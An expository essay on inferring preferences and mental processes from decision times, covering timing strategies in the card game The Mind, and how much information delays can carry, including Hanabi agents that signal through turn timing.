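An observer who knows the options can learn a lot about what someone prefers from how long several decisions take, without seeing the choices. This is true even if decision time doesn't reveal which way a decision leaned.

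Suppose Carla has to choose between keeping 60 and 80 points out of 100, with the rest going to someone else. If she takes a long time, her ideal share is probably near 70, halfway between the two. If she answers quickly, it is probably well away from 70, in either direction. If she answers this question quickly but hesitates between keeping 20 and 40, her ideal share is probably near 30. We can infer this without seeing either choice.

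Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024), in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, tested whether people can do this. They recorded 16 people, the "dictators", making decisions like Carla's. Then 46 observers watched 12 decisions by each dictator and estimated the split each dictator liked best. The observers always saw the two options. Depending on the dictator, they also saw the choices, the decision times, both or neither.

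| What observers saw besides the options | Correlation between their final estimates and the dictators' preferences |
|---|---|
| Neither choices nor times | 0.13 (not significant) |
| Times only | 0.41 |
| Choices only | 0.84 |
| Both | 0.84 |

People can learn about a stranger's preferences from decision speed alone, but they learn much more from choices. The decision times contained more information than the observers used. Bavard and colleagues estimated each dictator's preference with statistical models, once from the times and once from the choices, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.83.

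People learned less from the decision times than an ideal Bayesian observer would have. A simpler rule, which sorts decisions into fast and slow, described the observers better. After a slow decision, the observer moves their estimate towards the midpoint between the options. After a fast one, they assume the dictator chose whichever option was closer to their current estimate. An observer who follows this rule and starts with a wrong estimate can therefore take fast decisions as confirmation of it.

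Seeing decision times as well as choices didn't help, although Gates and colleagues' participants did learn more when they saw both. The difference may be due to how much the choices had already revealed. Gates and colleagues showed one or two choices, while twelve choices between different splits can reveal a preference fairly well without the times.

The observers had to be able to see the options. In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) show how people can misinterpret speed when they don't consider the options. Some researchers had found that people who decided quickly gave more to their group, and concluded that generosity is intuitive and selfishness takes deliberation. Krajbich and colleagues argued that the quick deciders might just have faced an easy choice.

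To test this, they gave 175 people 40 units of money each and let them contribute to a fund shared by a group of four. Every unit in the fund paid a fixed amount to each member. When it paid 0.3, contributing was expensive, and the quicker half of the participants gave 14 percent of their money while the slower half gave 38 percent. The pattern reversed when the same people played a version that paid 0.9, where contributing cost very little. The quicker half then gave 70 percent and the slower half 58 percent.

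They found something similar when people divided money with one other person. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1 seconds, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how strongly each person preferred the option they chose. *Social Environment Shapes the Speed of Cooperation* reports that in repeated games, people are faster to cooperate than to defect if those around them cooperate, and slower if those around them don't. A quick decision therefore suggests that one option seemed clearly better to that person in that situation, but we can't tell from it what kind of person they are unless we know the options.

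### Thinking, daydreaming and remembering

People may spend part of a pause daydreaming or trying to remember something, although we have so far assumed that they spend all of it deciding. In *Thinking about Thinking as Rational Computation*, Berke, Tenenbaum and colleagues used a sliding-block puzzle called Rush Hour to study how people tell these activities apart. Cars sit on a six-by-six grid and can move only forwards or backwards, and the player has to clear a path for the red car to leave.

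In the first experiment, 120 people watched videos in which an unseen character called Alex looked at a puzzle, paused, said they had "got it" and showed the solution. Participants knew that Alex sometimes daydreamed, and estimated how much of the pause Alex had spent daydreaming. Each of the 12 puzzles appeared with a 15-second pause and with a 30-second pause, so any difference in estimates between puzzles with the same pause had to come from the puzzles themselves.

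Berke and colleagues compared the answers with a model that has three parts:

1. A program works through the puzzle in the way an efficient thinker might, concentrating on the cars that look easiest to move out of the way. This gives an estimate of how many moves Alex would have to consider.
2. The model converts these mental moves into time, at an average of 1.8 seconds per move, and adds the possibility of a daydream.
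3. Bayes' rule then gives the likely amount of daydreaming for the pause that participants saw.

The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with participants' average judgments. The correlation was 0.84 for a version in which Alex searched through possible moves without looking for the easiest way, and 0.67 for a formula based only on the number of moves in the solution. Participants apparently considered how much thinking a puzzle needs, including thinking that isn't visible in the solution.

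In the second experiment, another 120 people learned that Alex had seen all the puzzles before, and estimated how much of each solution Alex remembered. The pauses now lasted between 1 and 10 seconds. Predictions from the same account of thinking, with memory in place of daydreaming, had a correlation of 0.90 with their judgments.

We can use the model's assumptions to see how much it helps to know how hard a puzzle is. Alex daydreams in half of all pauses, for up to 60 seconds, and the time per mental move varies around 1.8 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.65. Suppose there are only two equally common puzzles, an easy one that always takes four mental moves (about 7 seconds) and a hard one that always takes eight (about 14 seconds). The table shows the probability that Alex daydreamed.

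| Length of pause | Observer doesn't know which puzzle it is | Observer knows it is easy | Observer knows it is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 seconds | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| 15 seconds | 25% | 91% | 11% |
| 30 seconds | 98% | over 99% | 95% |

A 15-second pause is ambiguous to an observer who doesn't know the puzzle. It probably means the puzzle was hard, but Alex may have been daydreaming over an easy one. Most of the ambiguity disappears once the observer knows which puzzle it was. Knowing the puzzle makes hardly any difference for pauses of 7.5 or 30 seconds, because 7.5 seconds is short enough for focused thought on either puzzle and 30 seconds is too long for it on both.

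In Hanabi, a player can often judge how hard a partner's decision is by looking at the cards on the table. One way is to try solving the problem oneself, but this could be misleading. Someone who solves puzzles quickly might expect everyone to be quick, and accuse slower people of not paying attention.

Berke, Sterling and colleagues, in *No signatures of first-person biases in Theory of Mind judgments about thinking*, looked for this bias in 300 people. All but six said they had tried to solve at least some of the puzzles in their heads. Yet their speed at solving puzzles in a separate test was almost unrelated to how much daydreaming they attributed to Alex, with correlations of 0.02 and 0.04 in two analyses. A small bias may still exist, and participants also saw the solutions, so they could have judged the difficulty from those. Before they had seen any decisions, however, Bavard and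 colleagues' observers did tend to guess that a dictator shared their own preferences about dividing money.

A 2026 preprint, *People Reconstruct Others’ Cognitive Processes by Representing Their Minds as Computational Systems*, develops the approach into a general framework called Bayesian Inverse Reasoning. Four of its six experiments cover what someone is thinking about, how fast they reason, whether they are remembering and whether they are distracted. The other two suggest that people use their own thinking to estimate how demanding a problem is, but correct for differences between themselves and others.

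### What a quick answer means

Quick answers are ambiguous too. Richardson and Keil (2022), in *Thinking takes time*, retell a story in which a colleague gives the mathematician John von Neumann a puzzle. Two cyclists 20 miles apart ride towards each other at 10 miles per hour, while a fly travels back and forth between them at 15 miles per hour. How far does the fly travel before they meet? One can add up an infinite series of ever shorter trips, but it is easier to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. Von Neumann answered immediately, and his colleague assumed that he knew the trick, but von Neumann said he had added up the series.

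The colleague's inference was reasonable, since hardly anyone could do the sum that fast. Richardson and Keil found that even young children reason this way. They showed children and adults a puzzle about finding the shortest permitted route through a map. After either 3 or 20 seconds, a character announced that he had found the route.

In the first experiment, 90 children aged 5 to 10 and 45 adults judged whether a character was remembering the answer or working it out for the first time. They tended to think quick characters were remembering and slow ones were working it out, though 5- and 6-year-olds did no better than chance. Participants then guessed which of two characters had answered after 3 seconds, one who played fair or one whose special glasses showed him the answer. Most chose the cheat, including 71 percent of those aged 5 to 7.

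Other participants learned that the characters were new to the game and judged whether the characters had found the right answer. Children and adults expected the quick answers to be wrong. In a third experiment, participants couldn't see whether the character's map was easy or hard. Adults and children aged 6 to 8 inferred from a quick answer that it was easy.

The same three-second answer therefore suggested memory, cheating, a mistake or an easy puzzle, depending on which explanations Richardson and Keil offered. Their experiments show that children know thinking takes time and can use this to choose between two given explanations. In everyday life, nobody supplies the possible explanations, and Richardson and Keil note that both conscientious and distracted people take longer to answer, while both brilliant and hasty people answer quickly.

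Groups can suffer if they treat a quick answer as a sign of knowledge. Kuroda, Tump and Kurvers (2025) point out in *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads* that fast decisions often influence others more than slow ones, even though they may be wrong more often. A partner who habitually answers quickly may therefore persuade others without knowing any more than they do.

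### Telling the causes apart

Knowing how hard a task is can also mislead an observer who has overlooked a possible cause of a delay. Suppose Alex solves the easy puzzle in 7 seconds, but a slow internet connection delays the answer by another 8. An observer who knows that the puzzle is easy, but not that the connection is slow, will be 91 percent sure that Alex was daydreaming. An observer who doesn't know which puzzle it is will put the probability at only 25 percent, which is less wrong.

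Comparing several pauses can distinguish causes that a single pause cannot. A steady connection delay adds the same amount of time to every answer, including answers that need no thought. Caution mostly slows close decisions. In the drift diffusion model, moving the boundary from a = 1 to a = 2 raises the mean time for a clear decision (v = 2) from 0.48 to 1.00, but raises it for a close one (v = 0.2) from 0.99 to 3.80. Daydreaming delays only some answers, whether the task is easy or hard.

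Ana can tell whether Ben is cautious or has a slow connection if she can watch him make both easy and difficult decisions. This doesn't work if the connection delay varies unpredictably from one answer to the next, because the delay then looks much like daydreaming.

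## Rules for acting in the right order by waiting

To play in the right order, players of *The Mind* need a rule that turns their lowest card into a waiting time. Ana and Ben waited half a second per number, but infinitely many other rules would have ordered their cards just as well.

### Any increasing rule works if both players share it

Players of *The Mind* win or lose together, so no player gains by misleading another. In *A pure coordination game for the multi-agent card game The Mind*, Veldboer compares this to a game in which two people both score if they make the same choice and get nothing otherwise.

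Suppose Ana and Ben use the same function f to turn a card into a wait, and f gives every higher card a longer wait. If Ana's lowest card x is lower than Ben's lowest card y, then f(x) is shorter than f(y), so Ana's wait ends first and she plays x before Ben plays y. After each play, both start again with their lowest remaining cards, and the same argument covers the rest of the round. This is a separating rule because each card has its own wait, so anyone who knows the rule could work out the card from the wait.

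Waiting half a second per number satisfies the condition, and so does waiting the square of the card's number in hundredths of a second. Under the second rule, a player holds the 20 for 4 seconds and the 55 for about 30. Either rule works perfectly when both players follow it, but if Ana waits half a second per number while Ben uses squares, she plays a 40 after 20 seconds and he plays a 42 after 17.6, which is an error.

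The rules differ in speed. In *An agent-based model of the game "The Mind"*, Windt compares this to traffic, where any speed works if all drivers keep to it, but they would all prefer the fastest safe one.

Players may also take a long time to find out that their rules differ. *Modelling the game "The Mind" using Default Logic* (O'Callaghan, 2022) describes two players with perfect clocks who each hold one card. Some pairs of different rules still produce the right order for many deals. The players could be certain that their rules never conflict only after winning with all 4,950 possible pairs of cards.

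### Waiting in proportion to the gap

The simplest rule is linear. A player waits for the tempo multiplied by the gap between their lowest card and the last card played:

wait = τ × (lowest card − last card played)

Here τ is the tempo, and the last card played counts as 0 at the start of a round. With a tempo of 0.5 seconds, the holder of a 20 waits 10 seconds. If someone has just played a 20, the holder of a 55 waits another 17.5 seconds. Because the wait restarts with every card, small timing errors don't build up. Once one player runs out of cards, the other can play the rest immediately.

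People seem to play roughly like this. Theuwissen's *Time Perception in the game "The Mind"* found that 16 players' waits grew linearly with the gap, by about a second per number, although the analysis left out a player who had said he calculated odds instead.

The linear rule fails when the tempos differ. Suppose Ana plays at 0.5 seconds per number and Ben at 1 second. She plays a 30 after 15 seconds, while he would hold a 20 until 20 seconds have passed. If each has one card, the chance of an error is approximately

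½ × (1 − faster tempo / slower tempo)

which is 25 percent for Ana and Ben. Even if one tempo is only a quarter longer than the other, they get one deal in ten wrong.

Imperfect clocks have a similar effect. In *The Illusion of Seconds*, Mariasz (2023) had 23 people play against a computer and asked them after each card how long they had waited. According to the fitted trends, they typically waited about 5 seconds for a gap of 10 and misjudged the wait by 1.2 seconds, while for a gap of 50 they waited about 20 seconds and misjudged it by 5. Longer waits were less reliable, but the size of the gap explained only 18 percent of the variation in the errors. Players also misjudged the time more when the computer had fewer cards left, which Mariasz attributes to anxiety.

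Yang and colleagues point out a second weakness, which is that a linear player ignores the partner's silence. If Ana holds a 20 and Ben plays at exactly 0.5 seconds per number, then after 7 seconds of silence the only lower cards Ben could hold are 15 to 19. The chance that Ana should go next is already 80 in 85, or 94 percent, yet she waits another 3 seconds.

She also ignores how many cards he has. In level 1, the probability that his only card is higher than her 20 is 81 percent. In level 10, where each player has ten cards, the probability that all of his are higher is only 8 percent. The linear rule makes her wait 10 seconds in both levels.

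### Waiting until confident enough

Yang and colleagues' Bayesian player uses both kinds of information. The player repeatedly estimates the chance that its own lowest card is lower than the partner's, and plays as soon as this chance is large enough. The calculation has four steps.

1. **Prior.** The player lists the N cards that the partner could hold, leaving out their own cards and those already played. If the partner has m cards, the probability that the lowest is k is C(h, m−1) / C(N, m). Here h is how many of the N cards are higher than k, and C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r cards from n. With one card each, every possible card has a probability of 1/99.
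2. **Survival probability.** The player assumes that a partner whose lowest card is k is still waiting after t seconds with probability S(t) = exp(−(t / (τ × gap))^γ), where the gap runs from the last card played to k. This is called a Weibull distribution. The shape γ determines how the hazard rate changes. With γ = 1 it stays constant, and with γ = 2 it rises in proportion to the time waited.
3. **Posterior.** The player multiplies each card's prior by its survival probability. The chance that the partner's lowest card is higher is the total for the higher cards divided by the total for all cards.
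4. **Threshold.** The player plays at the first moment when this chance reaches a threshold θ.

After a pilot study, Yang and colleagues set τ to 0.5 seconds, γ to 2 and θ to 0.85.

Suppose that each player has one card and Ana holds the 20. Of the 99 cards that Ben might hold, 80 are higher, so the probability that Ana's card is the lower one starts at 80/99, or 80.8 percent, just below the threshold for playing. After 1.7 seconds of silence, the probability that Ben would still be waiting is 5 percent if he holds the 2, 63 percent for the 5, 89 percent for the 10 and 97 percent for the 19. These probabilities sum to 14.0 across all 19 lower cards and 79.5 across the 80 higher ones. The posterior probability that Ana's card is lower is therefore 79.5 / 93.5, or 85 percent, and she plays. A linear player with the same tempo would have waited 10 seconds.

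The Bayesian rule isn't always faster. The table gives the waits for other cards in the same situation.

| Card held | Chance at the start that the partner's card is higher | Linear wait | Bayesian wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 5 s | 0 s |
| 20 | 81% | 10 s | 1.7 s |
| 30 | 71% | 15 s | 6.7 s |
| 50 | 51% | 25 s | 22 s |
| 80 | 20% | 40 s | 75 s |
| 99 | 1% | 49.5 s | about 6 minutes |

The two rules give the same wait at about card 55. Above that, the Bayesian player needs a lot of evidence. A threshold of 85 percent means odds of 17 to 3. A player with the 20 starts at odds of 80 to 19, so silence has to multiply them by only 1.35. A player with the 80 starts at 20 to 79 and needs a factor of 22. A player with the 100 never reaches the threshold and can play only once the partner has no cards left.

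### Where the Bayesian rule goes wrong

When each player holds one card, a player whose card is 15 or lower has at least an 85 percent chance of holding the lower card (85/99 for the 15 itself). A Bayesian player therefore plays any of these cards immediately, so the rule doesn't separate them. If Ana holds the 6 and Ben the 13, both play at once and the order is a matter of luck. Both players have a card of 15 or lower in 210 of 9,900 deals, or about 2 percent.

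Above 15, a higher card always has a longer wait, so two Bayesian players with the same settings order these cards perfectly in level 1, even though each plays when only 85 percent sure. Ben uses the same threshold as Ana, so he would have played any card below 20 before she played hers. Ana is less than certain because she wrongly assumes that his waits follow the Weibull distribution and that he might well hold a 19 for several seconds. If she knew his rule, 1.7 seconds of silence would make her certain.

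Her doubts are justified if her partner is linear. By 1.7 seconds, a linear Ben with a tempo of 0.5 would have played his card only if it was a 1, 2 or 3, so she has played too early if he holds any card from 4 to 19. The chance of that is 16 in 99.

Two Bayesian players can also make mistakes when one has more cards left than the other. Suppose the last card was a 40, Ana has only the 45 left, and Ben has the 47 and two higher cards. For Ana, the chance that Ben's three unknown cards are all higher than hers is 81 percent, so she waits. For Ben, the chance that Ana's one unknown card is higher than his 47 is 89 percent, so he plays immediately. He plays too early, although both have followed the same rule exactly. Two linear players with the same tempo would have played these cards correctly, since their waits don't depend on how many cards the other holds.

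### Learning a partner's tempo

Both rules need a tempo, and partners may start with different ones. Yang and colleagues therefore built a version of each player that calibrates. After a card goes down, it divides the wait by the gap to get an observed tempo, then moves its own estimate part of the way towards it:

new tempo = (1 − η) × old tempo + η × wait / gap

This is a moving average in which recent cards count most, and η, set to 0.3, determines how quickly the estimate changes. Suppose Ana's estimate is 0.5 seconds and Ben plays a card 10 above the pile after 8 seconds. The observed tempo is 0.8 seconds, so her new estimate is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.59. If her next card is 20 above the pile, she waits 11.8 seconds instead of 10. After five such plays by Ben, her estimate would be 0.75.

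Windt's simulated players adjust their tempo only after errors. A player who played too early slows down by a fixed step, and anyone still holding a lower card speeds up by a fixed step. Windt ran the simulation with populations of 33 to 99 players who kept forming new groups. Their tempos moved closer together but never became equal. Players with nearly the same tempo seldom make mistakes, so they seldom adjust. If two players whose tempos are one step apart do make a mistake, the faster one slows down and the slower one speeds up, so they only swap tempos.

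O'Callaghan's players can get stuck in the same way. The first version of the model has two possible rules, and after a loss each player switches to the one the other has just used. They lose again and switch back, forever. The second version avoids this loop by letting only the player who went too early change rules. But these players never return to a rule they have rejected, so they can run out of rules without ever using the same one at the same time.

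Windt warns that adjusting after errors may also gradually make everybody faster or slower if the steps for speeding up and slowing down are badly balanced. Equal steps keep a pair's average tempo constant, but in a group of three, one premature card can cause one player to slow down and two to speed up, which shortens the average wait.

### Does learning from played cards make players too fast?

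A player who learns only from the cards a partner plays may overestimate the partner's speed. Suppose Ben's tempo is 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 seconds equally often, so he plays a 30 after 12, 15 or 18 seconds. Ana has a tempo of 0.5 and holds a 33, which she plays after 16.5 seconds if Ben has not yet played. She sees him play at 12 and 15 seconds, but when he would have waited 18, she mistakenly plays first. The tempos she observes average 0.45, although his true average is 0.5.

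If this happens repeatedly and she adopts 0.45, she will play her 33 after 14.9 seconds. She then sees only his fastest plays and concludes that his tempo is 0.4. If she holds a 60 instead, she waits long enough to see all his plays and estimates his tempo correctly. The bias is therefore strongest when the players' cards are close together, which is also when they most need an accurate tempo.

The moving average does not take Ben's silence into account. When Ana plays her 33 too early and Ben's 30 is revealed, she learns that he was still holding it after 16.5 seconds, so his tempo for that card was longer than 0.55. Survival probabilities can use this observation, because a long silence is more probable at a slow tempo than at a fast one. Yang and colleagues use them this way to work out which strategy a player was following, but not in the calibration itself. Theuwissen's computer model,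 which learns its tempo from the partner's cards, has a cruder safeguard, which is to give less weight to an estimate after it causes an error.

Cards played immediately add to the bias. A player whose partner has no cards left plays without waiting, whatever their usual tempo. If a calibrating partner counted such a card, the observed tempo would be zero and an estimate of 0.5 would drop to 0.35. The same happens when a Bayesian partner plays a low card at once. Dividing the wait by the gap gives the right tempo for a linear partner, but it can make a Bayesian partner with a tempo of 0.5 look much faster.

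One simulation is consistent with a bias towards speed. Velvis and Drijfhout, in *Evaluating multiple strategies in 'n'-player game The Mind*, include a strategy called the Copy Cat, which starts by counting and then copies the tempo of the cards that others play. In two-player games, it played too early far more often than the other strategies. Velvis and Drijfhout suggest that it overreacts after mistakes, but they also describe it as the strategy that makes no adjustment after mistakes. Learning only from visible plays would explain the result better, though perhaps not fully, since some partners speed up after the Copy Cat plays too early, and it then copies their faster tempo.

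### Playing by the odds

Some players might try to rely on the odds alone, without a tempo. The exact chance that all m of the partner's cards are higher than one's own is C(h, m) / C(N, m), where h of the N possible cards are higher. Hardly anyone can calculate this during a game, but players can approximate it. Each unaccounted-for lower card is in the partner's hand with probability m/N, so the chance that the partner has none of the l such cards is roughly (1 − m/N)^l.

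For the 20, the shortcut gives 82 percent in level 1, where the exact answer is 81, and 11 percent in level 10, where the exact answer is 8. The shortcut is exact when only one lower card is unaccounted for and too high when there are more, so a player who uses it tends to play a little too early.

A player must still turn the odds into a waiting time, and how it does this matters more than how accurate the odds are. Velvis and Drijfhout's "Mathematician" decides again in each short interval whether to play, with a probability roughly equal to the chance that its card is the lowest. Suppose two such players hold the 40 and the 60. In the first interval, the 40 is played with a probability of 61 percent and the 60 with a probability of 40 percent. Over all intervals, the 60 is played first in about 21 percent of cases, and both cards are played in the same interval in another 32 percent. Velvis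 and Drijfhout dropped the strategy because it did so badly.

Their "Statistician" uses similar odds much more successfully. It deals the unseen cards at random 100 times, finds the proportion of deals in which another player has a lower card, and multiplies this by the number of cards above the pile to get its wait. In a two-player game with one card each, the holder of the 20 waits about 20 intervals, the same as by counting. The odds work here because a higher card reliably leads to a longer wait.

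Velvis and Drijfhout ran 1,000 games with groups of two to four players who all used the same strategy. The players' counting speeds differed from the standard by up to 20 percent. Groups that counted won 79.9 percent of games, Statisticians 79.6 percent and Copy Cats 75.5 percent. Randomly mixed groups won only about 57 percent, but that comparison exaggerates the harm from mixing, because the mixed groups could include the "Uncertain One", a player with an increasingly erratic sense of time who did worst even among its own kind. In the two-player games, which are better evidence, every strategy except the Uncertain One did best with a partner of the same type.

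The throwing star, which lets every player discard their lowest card, made no difference in these simulations. Players won 571 of 1,000 games with it and 573 without it. The simulated players proposed using it when their own cards were close together, and people may well find better moments to use it.

### Speed and errors

In Veldboer's simulations, pairs of players used four rules in which the chance of playing fell with the gap and rose with time. The most patient rule, which treated every gap as 20 percent larger than it was, won the most games, and the most aggressive, which treated gaps as 20 percent smaller, won the fewest. However, the simulations favoured cautious rules because a single error ended the game and waiting carried no penalty.

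A higher threshold makes the Bayesian player slower but less likely to play too early. If Ana raises hers from 85 to 95 percent, she holds the 20 for 7.1 seconds instead of 1.7, and her risk of playing it too early against a linear partner with the same tempo falls from 16 in 99 to 5 in 99. If Ben raises his threshold too, they immediately play only the cards up to 5, and both hold such a card in 0.2 percent of deals.

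*Optimal Timer Based Selection Schemes* (Shah, Mehta and Yim, 2009) works out the best possible trade-off for a similar problem in wireless networks, where the radio node with the best connection, out of several, should transmit first. Each node knows only the quality of its own connection, and sets a shorter timer the better that quality is. If the two best nodes transmit within a short interval of each other, called the vulnerability window, their messages collide and the attempt fails.

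Any rule that gave better nodes shorter waits would succeed if timing were exact, but with a vulnerability window, some such rules work much better than others. A popular rule makes the wait inversely proportional to a node's quality. In Shah and colleagues' examples, this rule failed 2.3 to 3.2 times as often as the best rule, even after they had tuned it.

The best rule sorts the nodes into groups by quality, rather than giving every quality its own wait. Each group has one moment to transmit, and these moments are one vulnerability window apart. Spreading a group out within a window would gain nothing, because its members would collide anyway, and would leave less room for the next group.

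When two agents have time for n separate moments, the best rule divides their possible values into n + 1 equally likely groups, and an agent in the last group doesn't act in time. The attempt fails only if both agents are in the same group, so Shah and colleagues' formula for the chance of success simplifies to n / (n + 1).

Suppose two players of *The Mind* can tell plays apart only if they are at least half a second apart. Within 5 seconds they have 11 distinguishable moments to play and succeed about 92 percent of the time. Within 10 seconds they have 21 moments and succeed about 95 percent of the time. These figures treat the card values as continuous and count every collision as a failure, although in the card game about half of the collisions would be played in the right order by chance. Giving each card from 1 to 99 its own moment takes 49 seconds, and the result is almost exactly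 the linear rule with a tempo of half a second. With a shorter tempo, neighbouring cards would be too close together for the players to tell which came first.

How long to wait depends on the penalties for errors and delays. Shah and colleagues note that if speed were the only aim, the best rule would be for every node to transmit at time zero, which never succeeds. Under the printed rules of *The Mind*, players lose a life for an error but nothing for a delay, whereas Yang and colleagues told their AI players that speed and accuracy counted equally.

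## How much information a delay can carry

In *The Mind*, a delay conveys information only about the card the player is waiting to play, but with a timing code it can stand for anything the partners have agreed on. How much they can convey depends on how long they are willing to wait and how precisely they can produce and measure delays.

### With a perfect clock

Information theorists measure a message by the number of alternatives it was chosen from. A choice between two equally likely alternatives carries one bit, and a choice among four carries two. If a player is equally likely to act in any of n time slots, the delay therefore carries log₂(n) bits.

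Each extra bit doubles the number of slots needed. Eger and Gruss note that a modern processor can count about four billion ticks in a second, yet a single delay of up to one second would carry only about 32 bits. If the sender may act repeatedly, shorter delays convey more in the same time. The table compares codes whose delays last 1, 2, ..., n slots.

| Number of different delays | Bits per delay, all equally likely | Average delay | Bits per slot | Bits per slot with the best mix of delays |
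|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 slots | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.5 slots | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 5.5 slots | 0.60 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 50.5 slots | 0.13 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a method that Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, developed for symbols of unequal length, such as the dots and dashes of a telegraph. Let N(t) be the number of different sequences of delays that last exactly t slots. The last delay in a sequence lasts 1 slot, or 2, or 3 and so on, so

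N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2) + N(t − 3) + …

For long sequences, N(t) grows in proportion to Xᵗ for some number X. If we replace N(t) with Xᵗ and divide both sides by Xᵗ, we get Shannon's equation:

1 = X⁻¹ + X⁻² + X⁻³ + …

The right-hand side adds up to 1 / (X − 1), so X = 2. Each extra slot doubles the number of possible sequences, so the best rate is log₂(2) = 1 bit per slot.

In each slot the sender makes one yes-or-no choice, whether to act. To send a string of binary digits, the sender acts in the slots where the digit is 1 and stays still where it is 0, so every 0 is a null message. If both digits are equally common, half of the delays last one slot, a quarter last two and an eighth last three. On average, a delay lasts two slots and carries two bits.

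Agents should therefore use short delays for common messages. Shannon points out that telegraph operators already saved time this way by using the shortest symbol, a single dot, for E, the most common letter in English. Hanabi partners could do the same by using their shortest pause for the message they expect to need most often.

### With a human sense of time

People can't time a delay exactly, and their errors are larger for longer delays. According to *Psychophysical dissection of temporal error monitoring*, the standard deviation of a person's time estimates grows in proportion to the duration. In *Evidence of abnormal scalar timing property in alexithymia*, participants reproduced intervals of 1.6 and 1.8 seconds with a standard deviation of 20 to 24 percent of the interval.

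Evenly spaced delays work badly with errors like these. Suppose Ben signals with pauses of 1 to 9 whole seconds, and his standard deviation is 20 percent of the pause. When he aims for 8 seconds, his standard deviation is 1.6 seconds, so he will miss by more than half a second about three times in four. Ana will then read the wrong message, even with a stopwatch.

The delays should instead differ by a constant ratio. Ben could use pauses of 1, 3 and 9 seconds, each three times as long as the one before. Ana sets her limits at the geometric means of neighbouring pauses, so she reads anything below 1.7 seconds as the first message and anything above 5.2 seconds as the third. If Ben's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, she misreads about 0.4 percent of the pauses. With a ratio of 2, he could fit in four pauses, of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, but she would misread 6 percent.

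Each additional message needs a pause three times as long as the last, so the longest pause in a ten-message code would be 3⁹ seconds, or about five and a half hours. Even with a ratio of 2, it would be about eight and a half minutes.

We can put the three pauses into Shannon's equation to see how much the longest one contributes:

X⁻¹ + X⁻³ + X⁻⁹ = 1

The solution gives 0.58 bits per second if we ignore the occasional misreading. Without the 9-second pause, the rate would be 0.55. Ben should use that pause for fewer than 3 percent of his messages, so it adds very little if he can signal as often as he likes. In Hanabi, though, he acts only once per turn, and a third possible message raises what he can convey in a turn from 1 bit to 1.6.

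These figures apply if Ana measures the pause exactly. If her sense of time also has a 20 percent error, the two errors combine to about 28 percent, and she misreads 3.5 percent of the pauses in the three-message code.

Partners who don't know each other's habits do worse. *Analysis of Genetic and Non-Genetic Factors Influencing Timing and Time Perception* reports how long people took when they tried to produce intervals of 1 to 15 seconds by counting. On average they stopped too early, at 76 percent of a 3-second interval and 88 percent of a 15-second one. For intervals of 3 seconds or more, the spread between people was 27 to 31 percent of the average. With a spread of 30 percent, Ana would misread 4.5 percent of the pauses in the three-message code, even if she allowed for the average shortfall. But people who stopped early on one interval also tended to stop early on the others, so much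 of the spread was a stable personal tempo, which a partner could correct for by calibrating.

Counting can also change how the error grows with the length of the delay. *Time Production Intensively Studied in One Observer* describes earlier findings that counting either reduces the variation in a person's timing or makes it independent of the duration. In the second case, evenly spaced delays work well. If counting keeps Ben's standard deviation at 0.2 seconds however long he waits, he can use every whole-second pause from 1 to 9 seconds, and Ana will misread only about 1 percent of them. This conveys 3.2 bits per turn, twice as much as pauses of 1, 3 and 9 seconds.

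### Hanabi in 40 milliseconds

Computers can time delays much more precisely than people can. For their 2019 Hanabi agents, Eger and Gruss took the limit of 40 milliseconds per turn from a 2018 competition and divided it into ten slots of 4 milliseconds. An agent waited 0 to 4 slots to tell its partner which of the partner's five cards to play, and 5 to 9 slots to tell it which to discard.

On each turn, an agent

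1. measures how long its partner took, rounds this to the nearest slot and looks up what to do,
2. decides what the partner should do next, and
3. waits for the corresponding time before carrying out its own instruction.

The agent chooses its partner's next move by a short list of priorities. If the partner has playable cards, it should play the lowest. Otherwise it should discard a card that nobody needs any more or, if it has none, its highest card that isn't a 5. The rule has to be simple because one of the ten messages is a wait of zero, which leaves the agent less than 2 milliseconds to choose.

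Ten alternatives amount to 3.3 bits. A hint can convey more, because it names a colour or rank and shows which cards match. But it uses up a token and the whole turn, whereas the delay adds information to a move the agent makes anyway.

Eger and Gruss had each version play 10,000 games. Agents misread 1.46 percent of the messages, and the basic version scored 19.4 points out of 25 on average. Its main weakness was that agents could tell each other to play identical cards, even when they read every delay correctly. Suppose agents A and B both hold a red 1. A uses a delay to tell B to play its red 1. B sees that A also has a red 1, which is still playable, so B times its own play to tell A to play that card. A obeys, but B's red 1 is already on the table, so the play fails. B couldn't have foreseen this, because A's delay had indicated only the position of the card to play.

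The careful version avoids such collisions by never playing a card straight after the partner played one. If a token is left, the agent instead gives a random hint, and the partner ignores its content. This raised the average to 23.2 points, with a perfect score in almost 40 percent of games. The winner of the 2018 competition had averaged 20.57.

| Time per turn | Basic version | Careful version |
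|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 5.06 | 10.5 |
| 20 ms | 19.1 | 23.1 |
| 40 ms | 19.4 | 23.2 |
| 100 ms | 19.3 | 23.2 |

With only 10 milliseconds per turn, other activity on the computer disturbed the timing so much that agents misread 47 percent of the messages. Above 20 milliseconds, extra time made hardly any difference. When Eger and Gruss eliminated misreadings by letting the careful agents pass the intended delay through a shared variable, the average score was still 23.2. The remaining losses at 40 milliseconds therefore came from unlucky deals and the agents' simple strategy.

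The code also worked with more players, each instructing the next. The careful version averaged 23.3 points with three players and 21.7 with five. With five players, the last few cards are often in the wrong hands, and the agents do not plan for this.

The competition later raised its limit to one second per turn. Eger and Gruss suggest using the extra time to tell the partner both the identity and the position of a card in its hand, so that the two agents would not play the same card. With five positions and 25 kinds of card, plus five messages for discarding, this would take 130 slots. Each could last 7.7 milliseconds, almost twice as long as the slots that already worked.

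Both agents ran the same program, so unlike strangers, they shared the code from the start. Eger and Gruss also argue that their agents do not cheat.

### When the delay itself is random

So far the sender has controlled the delay, apart from small errors. But sometimes most of the uncertainty arises between the sender acting and the receiver noticing. In *Bits through queues*, Anantharam and Verdú (1996) calculated how much information can still get through.

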